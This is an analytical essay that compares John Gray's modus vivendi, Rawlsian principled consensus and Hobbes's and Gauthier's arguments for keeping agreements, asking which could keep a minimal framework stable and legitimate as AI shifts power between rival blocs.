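# Modus vivendi versus principled pluralism as the basis of a post-AI order

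## The question and the terms it needs

Modus vivendi and principled pluralism are two accounts of how people who disagree about the good life can live under common rules. In a modus vivendi, they settle on terms that each side can put up with. Principled pluralism is stricter, requiring the common rules to rest on moral principles that all sides can accept. The argument between the two goes back to the wars of religion in early modern Europe, when Catholics and Protestants had to work out whether toleration was a truce or something they owed each other.

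The rules in force when very capable AI arrives may last far longer than political rules usually do, because software can keep monitoring and enforcing them after human officials would have retired or lost interest. AI could also shift the balance of power within a few years. Parties therefore have a reason to agree on rules early, before anyone knows how strong each of them will be. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, says that people will have to make decisions during this transition that could set the course of the future indefinitely. Any basis for common rules then raises two questions, which may have different answers: does it keep the rules stable when power shifts, and does it make them legitimate?

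### Frameworks and lock-in

A *minimal framework* is a small set of common rules that lets parties with different values live by those values without fighting. "Minimal" describes the number and reach of the rules, which can still be strong and can burden some parties more than others. For example, a ban on forced conversion is a small burden on a group that seeks no converts but a heavy one on a group that believes it is saving souls.

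*Lock-in* means that a rule or institution has become extremely hard for anyone to change and will stay that way for a very long time. The definition concerns the rule as people live under it, because a text can be hard to amend and still have little effect. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, barred racial discrimination in voting. The clause was entrenched and never repealed, but the right it protected was not locked in, because Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting for much of the following century.

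Some lock-in can be desirable. Forethought wants the world to keep many futures open, and it also wants the structures that keep them open to be hard to overturn, which means locking in those structures. A minimal framework is appealing because it fixes a few points so that nearly everything else can stay open. This works only if those points are well chosen, since mistakes in them would last too.

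### Stability and legitimacy

*Stability* is the tendency of people to keep following an agreement after circumstances change. A rule can be stable without being locked in. Swedes drove on the left fairly reliably for more than two centuries, then switched to the right on a single Sunday in September 1967 because parliament had decided on it.

*Legitimacy* is the moral standing of an order to bind those who live under it. In the sociological sense, an order is legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. An order can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, as when people are deceived or frightened into belief, or when they turn against a decent constitution. The moral sense is the one that matters here. Philosophers disagree about where this standing comes from (consent, fair procedure and justifiability to each person are the usual candidates), but nearly all their views imply the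 same verdict in some cases.

Ancient Sparta was a very stable order with no moral claim on the people at the bottom of it. From around the seventh century BC, the Spartans held the people of neighbouring Messenia as helots, bound labourers who worked the land for Spartan masters. According to Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, Spartan magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that a Spartan could kill one without religious guilt. The order survived helot revolts, the most serious in the 460s BC, and lasted some three centuries, until Thebes defeated the Spartan army at Leuctra in 371 BC and freed Messenia soon afterwards.

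The Weimar Republic had the opposite problem. It began with unusually strong democratic credentials but lost its defenders over fourteen years of defeat, inflation, unemployment and street violence. German women and men elected a national assembly in January 1919, and the three parties most committed to a parliamentary republic won about three quarters of the vote. The assembly adopted a constitution that summer by 262 votes to 75. In June 1920 the same three parties lost their majority for good. By July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, held more than half the seats between them, and in March 1933 the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament.

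The helots' servitude ended because the balance of power changed, which no one in Sparta wanted or planned. People disadvantaged by an ordinary treaty can at least wait for a similar change. Lock-in would prevent one, so legitimacy matters more for a permanent framework than for an ordinary treaty.

### Two senses of modus vivendi

"Modus vivendi" is Latin for "way of living", and diplomats use the phrase for a provisional arrangement between parties whose dispute remains unresolved. Political philosophers use it in two senses, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

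John Rawls gave the phrase *modus vivendi* its narrow sense in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He used it for an agreement that each party keeps purely out of self-interest, given how strong the others are. If one party grows strong enough to do better by breaking the terms, it no longer has a reason to keep them. Rawls contrasted this with the arrangement he preferred, an *overlapping consensus*, in which each party endorses the same political principles for moral reasons drawn from its own worldview.

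John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), and later writers such as John Horton use "modus vivendi" more broadly, to mean negotiated terms of coexistence that people keep for mixed reasons. These reasons include interest, and may also include habit, a shared culture, a horror of war, or a moral belief that the other side's way of life has some worth.

Gray and Horton are therefore not defending the kind of settlement that Rawls calls unstable. If people keep the terms partly because they would be ashamed to break them, they still have that motive when their relative strength changes. But a long-lived settlement that drew on custom and mutual respect is also poor evidence that self-interest alone would have held it together.

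To avoid confusing the two senses, this report uses *truce* for what Rawls means by "modus vivendi", an agreement that each party keeps only because doing so serves its interests. It uses *modus vivendi* in Gray's wider sense, except when discussing Rawls's own argument. A truce can last a long time. The Korean armistice of 1953 still holds, and neither government has to think well of the other for it to hold.

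### Two blocs and a small community

To see the difference, suppose that two large blocs, A and B, are equally strong. Most people in A prize individual choice above almost everything. B is built around a common faith, and its people think a life without duties to that faith is wasted. C is a small community between them that wants to go on farming and worshipping as its grandparents did. C has almost no power because it has hardly any army, no advanced chips, and little that anyone needs to buy.

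All three accept a minimal framework with three rules. Nobody may use force across a border. Anyone may leave the community they live in (free exit). Nobody may tamper with the system that enforces the other two.

Each party gives something up. Under the ban on force, A has to tolerate B raising children in ways that A considers cruel. Free exit threatens B and C more than A, because a community that depends on shared observance can empty out if the young are free to go, and C is small enough for a few hundred departures to matter. The other two rules depend on the rule against tampering, because a party that could quietly rewrite the enforcement system would have no need to break the framework openly.

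A might sign the agreement because it expects to lose more than it would gain from war with an equal, in which case A is keeping a truce. It might instead sign because it believes that forcing a way of life on others is wrong, in which case A has accepted a principle. An observer could not tell which on the day of signing, because A signs the same text and keeps its troops at home either way. The two motives lead to different behaviour only once A or B has pulled ahead and could gain by breaking the terms.

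A and B each have a reason for restraint because the other is strong, but C is not strong enough to give either of them such a reason. Under a truce, C is safe only if A and B each object to the other taking it over, or if taking it over is not worth the trouble, and C does not control either condition.

### How AI could move the balance

The United States and China are the real pair closest to A and B. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level performance across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new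 military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects.

All five apply to the example, but not all of them favour the leader. If A's economy grows faster, A can outspend B on everything else, and new weapons would directly affect the rule against force. If A controls what people read and hear, it could persuade B's young people to leave, using free exit to drain B without force. Losing control of AI systems could ruin the bloc that built the most capable ones. Political effects could hurt that bloc too, since mass unemployment or unrest in A would weaken it however good its models were. CNAS recommends programs to cushion such effects on society.

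CNAS also warns that a state which builds AGI does not automatically gain geopolitical dominance. The state has to apply the technology to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it may be unable to turn the technology into power. It may also be unclear who is ahead. CNAS divides the race into four phases (both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, both have it), but adds that the phases might blur if the arrival of AGI is neither a single event nor observable by outsiders. A truce between A and B depends on each side's estimate of the other's strength, and those estimates could be badly wrong.

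The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014). If A had such an advantage, neither B's strength nor an alliance of B and C would give A any reason for restraint.

The public figures on AI leads show nothing that large, and they support different conclusions. The gap in model quality is a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares the best models whose weights anyone can download with publicly available closed models. It counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag fluctuates. Kimi's was 64 days when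 its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, so the order of magnitude looks sound. Raschka notes that closed labs may have better unreleased models, in which case the true gap would be larger.

The gap in hardware is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales. Their estimate, published in November, was that the site's computing capacity equaled about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity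 of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the interval is about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data center directory, projects 141,000 for early 2028. These figures are for single sites, and the gap between countries' total capacity could be larger or smaller. Still, a bloc in B's position could match A's models within a few months but be unable to run nearly as many copies of them.

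How much a three-month lag matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that the gains are becoming harder to measure. The time a horizon takes to double is better established than the length of the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3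 in either direction.

Suppose horizons doubled every four months. A 93-day lead would then be about three quarters of a doubling, so the leader's horizon would be about 1.7 times the follower's. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, the ratio would be only 1.35. The conversion is rough because Raschka's index and METR's tasks measure different things, but it shows how the gap in capability can grow while the lead in days stays the same.

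A lead could also compound. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. If A moved at twice the old pace and B at the old pace, a three-month lead would grow to fifteen months after a year, measured in months of progress at the old pace. B would probably speed up too, since its own AI researchers would be only a few months behind A's, and A's methods might leak. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first, and B could plan the same against A.

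## John Gray's modus vivendi

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray argues that liberals have held two incompatible ideas of toleration. He counts Locke, Kant and Rawls among those who hope for a rational consensus on a single way of life or kind of regime. Others, beginning with Hobbes, want terms on which people who live differently can share a country. Gray sides with the second group and bases his case for peace on a claim about what is good for people. He argues that there are many human goods, some of which cannot be ranked against each other, and that different ways of life embody different goods. No single regime is therefore best for everyone. Gray concludes that politics should seek terms of peace that many kinds of regime can meet, which is the step most open to objection.

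### Goods without a ranking

Gray's argument starts from value pluralism, which he developed from the work of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It claims that there are many genuine goods which conflict and do not all fit on one scale. Two values can conflict, as peace and justice do when a peace deal lets the people behind a massacre go free. A single value can also support conflicting claims. If a state seized a community's land long ago, justice supports both the descendants' claim to the land and the claim of the families who have worked it for generations since. Whole ways of life can conflict too. Bacon (2010), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a critical study of Gray, quotes his example of the virtues in Homer's epics and those in the Sermon on the Mount, which nobody can judge from a neutral standpoint.

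Gray calls two goods, such as two lives, *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One of his examples is the lives of a day trader and a monk. We can score each life on two goods, enterprise and contemplation, and call one life better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The trader gets (9, 1) and the monk (1, 9), so neither life is better. If the monk then gets a quieter cell, his score rises to (1, 9.5). His new life is better than his old one but still no better than the trader's. If the two lives had been equal to begin with, any improvement to one would have put it ahead. For the philosopher Joseph Raz, the mark of incommensurability was that neither option is better and one can be improved without becoming better than the other.

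Gray claims that there are no correct weights for the two goods. Someone who believes in a single scale will disagree and say that the scores only need weights. If the two goods count equally, for example, the trader and the monk tie at 10, and the quieter cell then puts the monk ahead. Gray does not conclude that the choice is arbitrary, since a particular person can have good reasons to become a monk.

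According to Bacon, Gray's books of the mid-1990s held that incommensurable values could not be compared at all, whereas the weaker claim in *Two Faces* allows endless comparison and denies only a comparison of overall value. The change matters because people often confuse having no common scale with having no ranking, as Rossi (2017) points out in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism*. Someone can rank three holidays without measuring any of them, so Gray needs there to be no ranking, not merely no common scale.

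According to Rossi, Gray's main evidence for value pluralism is that it fits the way moral choices feel, so the burden of proof falls on those who deny it. This evidence is decent but far from conclusive, since a woman torn between two careers may feel that way only because she does not know how either would turn out. Gray answers that some conflicts remain after the uncertainty is gone, because people can agree completely on what peace and justice are and still have to choose between them.

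### From ways of life to regimes

For Gray, a way of life has many members, spans generations, has distinctive practices and excludes some people. He admits that the boundaries are unclear. One could say that the two communities in Northern Ireland share a way of life and differ over which state to belong to, or that they have two ways of life. A Hoover Institution review of the book argues that this vagueness hides a problem. Soldiers, traders and monks all live comfortably in liberal societies and chose their lives there, so they give no reason to look beyond liberalism. The objection is fair to those examples. Bloc B and community C support Gray's case better, since people there are born into a common life that might not survive if everyone treated it as one option among many.

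Regimes differ because they settle conflicts between values differently. People in Europe and America value both free expression and freedom from persecution, but several European countries restrict hate speech, while American judges regularly strike down such restrictions. Singapore permits every religion but forbids proselytism, which Gray considers a legitimate way to keep the peace there. He thinks an appeal to rights will not settle such cases, because a right has no content until people decide which human interests it should protect, and they disagree about that.

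This argument has a gap, because even if no single life is best, one regime might still be best if it makes room for the most kinds of life. Many liberals defend their regime on this ground. Gray can reply that no regime makes equal room for everyone. Free exit, for example, burdens C far more than A. If C could hold its young people until they turned 21, the community would be safer, but some of those young people would be miserable. A pluralist can defend more than one settlement between these interests. That seems right, but a liberal regime is still one of the defensible ones. Gray accepts this, and also that some regimes are better than others.

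### The universal minimum

Gray adds that some regimes are thoroughly illegitimate. He believes in universal human evils, which Bacon lists from the book: genocide, institutionalized torture, the suppression of minorities, the humiliation of citizens, religious persecution, destruction of the environment, and a general failure to meet basic needs. Gray bases the list on the argument that people suffer these things in much the same way whatever they believe, not on universal agreement. Cockram (2021), in *A counter-enlightenment of the present*, quotes the resulting test for governments, under which a regime is illegitimate to the extent that its survival depends on systematic injury to a wide range of basic human interests.

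This is why Gray's modus vivendi is more than a truce. Sparta fails Gray's test however stable it was, because its order depended on injuring the helots. By the same minimum, if A and B agreed to divide C between them and suppress its religion, Gray could call the result illegitimate even if they kept their truce perfectly, though he could not promise C that anyone would help.

Bacon argues that Gray cannot hold both the universal minimum and value pluralism, since pluralism as deep as Gray's rules out any universal standard. As a general claim this goes too far, because an incomplete ranking can still place some lives below all the others. If a third life is added to the earlier example, that of a slave in a mine with scores of (0, 0), the trader's and the monk's lives still cannot be ranked against each other, but both are better than the slave's.

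Bacon's doubts about where to set Gray's minimum are more convincing. What humiliates one person may not humiliate another, and a missionary whose faith commands him to make converts could call Singapore's rule religious persecution. Cockram takes up a similar objection from the political theorist Matt Sleat, that deciding which rights belong on the list is itself a political act, so the minimum cannot be a neutral test. Cockram would have Gray drop the minimum and call a regime legitimate if the people living under it find it acceptable, on the assumption that people will not accept the intolerable. That is a large assumption about people who may have no way to refuse. It seems better to keep the list and admit that it is clear only in core cases such as genocide, which people can recognize without a theory of humiliation.

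### The warrior's objection

The last step in Gray's argument, from the existence of many goods to the pursuit of peace, is the hardest to defend. In a review for Times Higher Education, *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism* (2001), Roger Hausheer imagines a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate others, or die fighting, than coexist with them. It is unclear on what ground a pluralist could object, and Gray himself includes Homer's warriors in his list of ways of life.

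One of Gray's answers is that conquest usually brings the universal evils with it. The other is that all or nearly all ways of life have interests that make coexistence worth pursuing. He denies that peace is a supreme value which every way of life must honour. Cvijanović (2006), in *Modus Vivendi*, quotes him as saying that peace is worth pursuing "only insofar as it advances human interests". Gray thinks that ways of life with no interests in common with others are rare or no longer exist. Cvijanović doubts that this argument would persuade Osama bin Laden or Ayatollah Khomeini, who regarded the American way of life as an absolute evil.

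The appeal to interests works as long as the warrior loses more by fighting than he gains. If bloc A could defeat B with few losses, war might be in A's interest, and Gray would have only the moral answer left. That answer gives other people grounds to condemn A, but it restrains A only if A's own people care about the evils on the list.

Value pluralism removes one motive for conquest. A crusader attacks because he thinks the other side lives in error, and he would lose that reason if he came to see its way of life as good too. But someone who wants another society's mines or chip factories can admire its way of life and invade anyway. Pluralism therefore helps most in conflicts over how to live.

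Even there, the crusader has to accept value pluralism, and so would the people of B, whose faith teaches the opposite. Gray says in *Two Faces* that he does not aim to convert the world to value pluralism, but in his reply to critics he says that modus vivendi "cannot be decoupled" from it. Bacon finds this bizarre, since it asks people to accept the terms but not the truth behind them. Gray defends this by saying that many worthwhile lives have rested on illusions. Bacon answers that people seldom live by what they know to be an illusion, which looks like a decisive objection to asking the people of B to become pluralists. Horton (2006), in *John Gray and the Political Theory of Modus Vivendi*, avoids the problem by making modus vivendi depend less on value pluralism.

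### How liberal is a decent modus vivendi?

A government that avoided everything on Gray's list would not torture, persecute believers or suppress minorities, and much of any liberal bill of rights forbids the same things. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, argued before *Two Faces* appeared that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes. The Hoover Institution's reviewer offers an explanation, using one of Gray's own cases. A second-generation Asian-American woman has to choose between an arranged marriage and a Western courtship, a choice her grandmother may never have faced. Once people live among several ways of life, they have to choose between them, and people who choose how to live are already moving toward the individual autonomy that liberals prize.

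Gray answers in the book that Japan and Singapore modernized without adopting personal autonomy as a core value, and that his minimal standards are "not liberal values writ large". The reviewer points to young people in Asia who resent their parents' customs.

Mehta seems about half right. Gray's list contains no right to vote and no right to leave one's community, and a regime could meet it while favouring one religion. The Ottoman Empire, which Cvijanović says Gray nearly treats as a model, let Christian and Jewish communities run their own courts for family matters but gave non-Muslims a lower legal status. By Gray's later standards, that status looks much like humiliation, so the Ottoman settlement would have to become more liberal to pass, though it need not become a liberal democracy. In the three-party framework, free exit is the most liberal rule, and a modus vivendi could omit it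 or leave its details to each community. B and C would probably prefer that, but their members who wanted to leave would be worse off.

### Stability and the Enlightenment

To answer Rawls's worry about shifts in power, Gray has to name motives that one side would still have after pulling ahead. His book offers two: the belief that other ways of life have worth, and a horror of the universal evils. Both rest on claims that Gray considers true of all human beings, which exposes him to criticism because he blames the Enlightenment for wanting to remake society on universal principles. Bacon concludes that Gray has kept the two features of Enlightenment liberalism he most dislikes, its universal standards and its wish to transform what people believe.

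In *Reply to Critics* (2006), Gray argues that value pluralism is not a kind of relativism and does not support liberalism's universal claims. He can therefore answer the charge of inconsistency by holding that some truths about good and evil are universal but no form of government is. He concedes in *Two Faces* that his view resembles Rawls's in some ways.

It also changes the comparison with Rawls. If A gains the power to crush C but leaves it alone because A's people think crushing it would be evil, A is acting on a principle. Gray's modus vivendi would then be stable for much the same reason as a principled agreement. His distinctive contribution would have to come from the other motives he allows, such as habit or attachment to institutions that have worked. These motives are real, and Bacon accepts that people can come to support the institutions a compromise has produced. But such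 attachments may form more slowly than AI shifts the balance of power.

### A version without moral truth

Some AI researchers have reached a similar position without Gray's theory of value. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. They see this assumption behind much work on AI alignment, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. The title's image comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing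 a quilt.

They propose that AI systems have access to the context in which they act, that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, that the systems keep learning from approval and sanctions as norms change, and that many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, share control. A comedy-writing assistant and a technical support assistant could then run on the same base model, with a mildly offensive joke acceptable only from the comedy assistant. The supplier of the base model would still maintain fundamental safety guardrails for both, so a few companies might end up writing a sort of minimal framework.

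Leibo and colleagues do not cite Gray, but they agree with him on a good deal. They treat deep disagreement as normal and think shared institutions hold a society together where shared values do not. They differ from him mainly about morality. Gray holds that the good does not depend on anyone's perspective and that some evils are evils for every human being, whereas Leibo and colleagues consider morality a human invention. They support condemning war crimes, but as a practical safeguard of pluralism and "not as timeless universal values". Gray would probably object to being grouped with them, since Bacon reports that he dismisses Rorty as a relativist.

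Each position has a weakness. Leibo and colleagues ask people only to proceed as if disagreement will last, which B's believers can do while still holding that theirs is the one true faith. This avoids the difficulty that conversion poses for Gray, but it leaves Leibo and colleagues with a weaker argument against a conqueror. If the reason to condemn atrocities is that doing so helps keep a plural society together, a bloc that no longer wants such a society has no reason to condemn them.

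### Terms that stay renegotiable

Gray would object to locking in almost any detailed list of rules. In *What Comes After Liberalism*, Gardels recalls a conversation in London some twenty years earlier in which Gray criticized treating disputes such as abortion as matters of fundamental right. Gray said this makes the answer permanent and politicizes the judges. He preferred political bargains that are "renegotiable over time" and can differ between jurisdictions, since values and technology change. He applies the same reasoning to the minimum standards he himself defends. In a passage from *Two Faces* quoted in Cockram's paper, he denies that there can be a "once-and-for-all list" of human rights, because the evils they guard against change. A list drafted in 1900, for example, would probably not have protected people from a state that could read every message they sent.

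Suppose that A, B and C lock in the three-rule framework's ban on force across borders, and fifty years later B begins to exterminate a minority inside its territory. The ban would forbid a rescue. Gray thinks that neither peace nor justice always comes first, so he would want the parties to be able to reconsider the ban. He could accept the rule against tampering if it forbids only secret changes to the enforcement system, since the parties could still revise the terms openly, but not if it forbids all changes. His view suggests locking in a procedure for changing the terms and leaving the terms themselves open.

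A procedure for bargaining does little for a party with no bargaining power, as Gray's favourite historical case shows. He told Gardels that the jurisdictions of late medieval Europe found a modus vivendi because they had to negotiate, with "none powerful enough to simply dominate the other". He granted that the period was full of inequality and of discrimination against minority religions. In the thirteenth century northern French crusaders crushed the Cathars of Languedoc, and in 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England. Kings, bishops and cities bargained with one another, but groups without arms or strong allies had to accept whatever terms the others set, as C would.

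So Gray's two remarks are in tension once AI can shift the balance. Renegotiation lets A and B correct mistakes while they are equals, but it also lets A rewrite the terms after pulling ahead. Lock-in would protect B and C from that but would also preserve the mistakes. The parties could instead require everyone's consent to any change, including C's, but this comes close to lock-in because any party could then block every correction. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth a single deputy could veto legislation, and the veto obstructed reform for decades before the country's neighbours began to partition it in 1772.

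A veto also needs someone able to uphold it. Leibo and colleagues want institutions strong enough to stop any one community from dominating the others, with feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they do not explain how to build such mechanisms. Cvijanović discusses the political theorist Zoran Kurelić's objection that a world with one superpower lacks the balance modus vivendi requires, and replies that weaker states can still combine against the strongest. Many historical cases support this reply, including the coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler. But it fails if one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition the others could not stop that actor even by combining.

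## The Hobbesian truce and its need for rough equality

The best-known argument for a truce also starts from the power of the weak to combine against the strong. Thomas Hobbes, who spent the English Civil War in exile in Paris, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who care only about their own survival have reason to make peace, because even the weakest of them can kill the strongest. Unlike Gray's argument, his doesn't depend on a theory of value, but it does depend on people being dangerous to one another.

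### From equality to fear

Hobbes claims in chapter 13 that even the strongest man is not safe, since a weak man can kill him by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind than in body, and jokingly offers as evidence that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a good sign that something is equally distributed.

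Hobbes argues that people with equal abilities have equal hopes, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. They fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. The fight for safety matters most here, because it can start between people who would both prefer to be left alone. A farmer may not want his neighbour's land but be unable to tell whether the neighbour wants his. Waiting is then riskier than striking first, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence". Because some people enjoy conquest, he thinks even those content with a modest holding must expand or eventually lose it.

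Hobbes defines war as any period in which people are known to be willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no fighting takes place. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency over many days rather than a single shower. A and B would therefore still be at war after signing the framework, unless they had some assurance beyond the signatures. Hobbes says that kings always live this way, in the posture of gladiators, with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Their subjects, however, escape the misery that war between individuals would bring, because the same defences protect their work. This supports the case for a truce between blocs, which might be tolerable for a very long time.

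### Promises and the sword

Hobbes argues that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people toward peace, and that they can work out its terms by reason. He calls these terms laws of nature, by which he means conclusions about how to stay alive. People should seek peace wherever they have hope of it, and otherwise defend themselves by any means. They should give up their right to take whatever they like, as far as others will do the same. And they should keep their covenants, which are contracts that at least one side has to perform later.

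The difficulty is who goes first. Suppose A and B agree that each will dismantle half its missiles, A in January and B in June. Once A has done so, B has what it wanted, and its promise is its only reason to act in June. A can foresee this, so it would be foolish to start. Hobbes therefore holds that without a common power over the parties, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither has yet performed. In his view, the laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but to act on that wish only when doing so is safe.

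The suspicion has to come from something new, since a danger that did not stop someone from promising does not excuse breaking the promise later. In Hobbes's example, a weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. If B signs the framework knowing that A may pull ahead, that possibility does not release B, but a sudden leap in A's weapons very likely would. A shift in power can therefore undo a truce in two ways, because A stops fearing B and B gains a new reason to fear A.

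Hobbes's solution is a sovereign, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words" (*Leviathan*, Part II). A small alliance gives too little security, and a large crowd gives none if its members follow their own judgement or unite for only one war. So everyone agrees with everyone else to let one person or assembly use the strength of all. The sovereign's punishments must outweigh what people expect to gain by breaking their word. If cheating on the missile deal is worth 10 to B, a certain punishment of 15 is enough, and A can safely dismantle its missiles in January. If B has an even chance of escaping, the punishment has to exceed 20.

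No sovereign rules A and B. An AI system might one day become their sovereign, but without one, they need some other reason to keep their word.

### The Foole's question

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines an objector he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called unjust. But he asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them, particularly when the benefit would let them ignore the power of everyone else. Such a benefit is close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

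Hobbes limits his reply to covenants that a power can enforce or that the other side has already performed, as A has by June. He argues that we should judge a choice by what the person could expect, so a traitor who becomes king by luck still chose badly. He adds that nobody can survive a war of all against all without allies, and that allies will not knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. Such a man may hide what he is, but then his survival depends on others' mistakes, which he cannot count on.

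Someone who breaks a covenant gains *g*, but there is a chance *p* that his allies will find out and expel him, and he would then lose their protection, which is worth *L*. Breaking the covenant benefits him on average only if *g* is greater than *p* times *L*. For someone whose life depends on allies, *L* might be 1,000. Even a one-in-ten chance of expulsion is then an average loss of 100, which outweighs a gain of 50. Someone so strong that allies add only 40 to his safety would come out 10 ahead with the same gain, even if he were certain to be found out and expelled.

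Hobbes's reply therefore works only while the covenant-breaker still needs allies, and the Foole chose a case in which he no longer does. Hobbes also says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win a throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to take it from him the same way. This is a fair answer to a party still seeking dominance, which might fail and be left with a broken treaty and a frightened neighbour, but it has little force against a party that is already dominant and that nobody can copy.

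A may not know which of these parties it is. Hobbes says that without a government, only battle reveals who is stronger. This uncertainty helps B as long as A's leaders are cautious. But Hobbes also says that almost everyone overrates his own wisdom, and leaders who also overrated their lead would attack too soon.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer Hobbes's Foole without relying on a sovereign. The table gives payoffs for a single round between A and B, with A's payoff first.

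| | B keeps the terms | B breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the terms** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks them** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains by breaking the terms whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps them, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks them. The same is true of B, so both break the terms and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier calls a party that reasons this way a *straightforward maximizer*.

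A *constrained maximizer* keeps a fair agreement with anyone she expects to keep it too, as long as she does better than if nobody cooperated. She keeps it even when the other side has already done its part and she would not be punished for breaking it. Two constrained maximizers who recognize each other get 3 each, while a straightforward maximizer whom everyone recognizes gets 1. Gauthier concludes that even someone who cares only about her own payoff has reason to become a constrained maximizer.

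The standard objection is that this works only if other people can tell which kind she is. If they cannot, a straightforward maximizer can pose as a constrained one and collect 5. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not perfectly.

Suppose that half of a population are constrained maximizers and the other half are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and each gets 3. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20% of the time, getting 5 and leaving the other with 0. In every other meeting, both get 1. Constrained maximizers then average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. If recognition falls to 60% and deception rises to 40%, the averages become 1.4 and 1.8, so straightforward maximizers now do better.

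In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out limits on how translucent the actors can be, but still found it defective as a strategic argument, since it arguably covers only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The worked example has the same weakness, because it fixes the share of constrained maximizers at half. A and B have no such population to join, and each must choose while the other is also choosing.

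Blocs are also harder to judge than people. B can study A's laws and record, but the record comes from years when A benefited from keeping the terms, and A's next government may differ in character.

Once A is far enough ahead, the truce would fail even if each side could read the other's disposition perfectly. Suppose open conflict now gives A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of −5, while peace still gives each 3. A constrained maximizer keeps the terms only if it does better with cooperation than without it, and A no longer does. By reading A's disposition, B would learn only that A was about to attack. Gauthier might reply that A should go by what it expected when it signed. But A would then have to act on a calculation it made years earlier, when it was weaker, and critics such as Derek Parfit deny that acting on a disposition must be rational just because acquiring it was.

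### What rough equality requires

Both answers to the Foole assume that each party can make the other lose more than it gains from a breach. A party can do this alone or with allies who would really come to its aid, and it does not need equal strength. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland with a far larger army, and after heavy losses settled for about a tenth of the country. If A would gain 20 by seizing B, and B could inflict losses of 30, the premise holds even if A is five times stronger. If A then improves its defences and cuts those losses to 10, the premise fails, although B is as strong as before.

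Rough equality is a safer assumption for individuals than for states. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that even the strongest man must sleep, but a state can post guards in shifts. A weak man can still kill a strong one with a knife, and a weak state's closest equivalent is a nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike. A state with such an arsenal could fall far behind a rival in wealth and AI and still give the rival good reason to fear it, unless the rival found a way to destroy or block the missiles. A lead in AI models or chips is therefore not enough to show that rough equality has ended.

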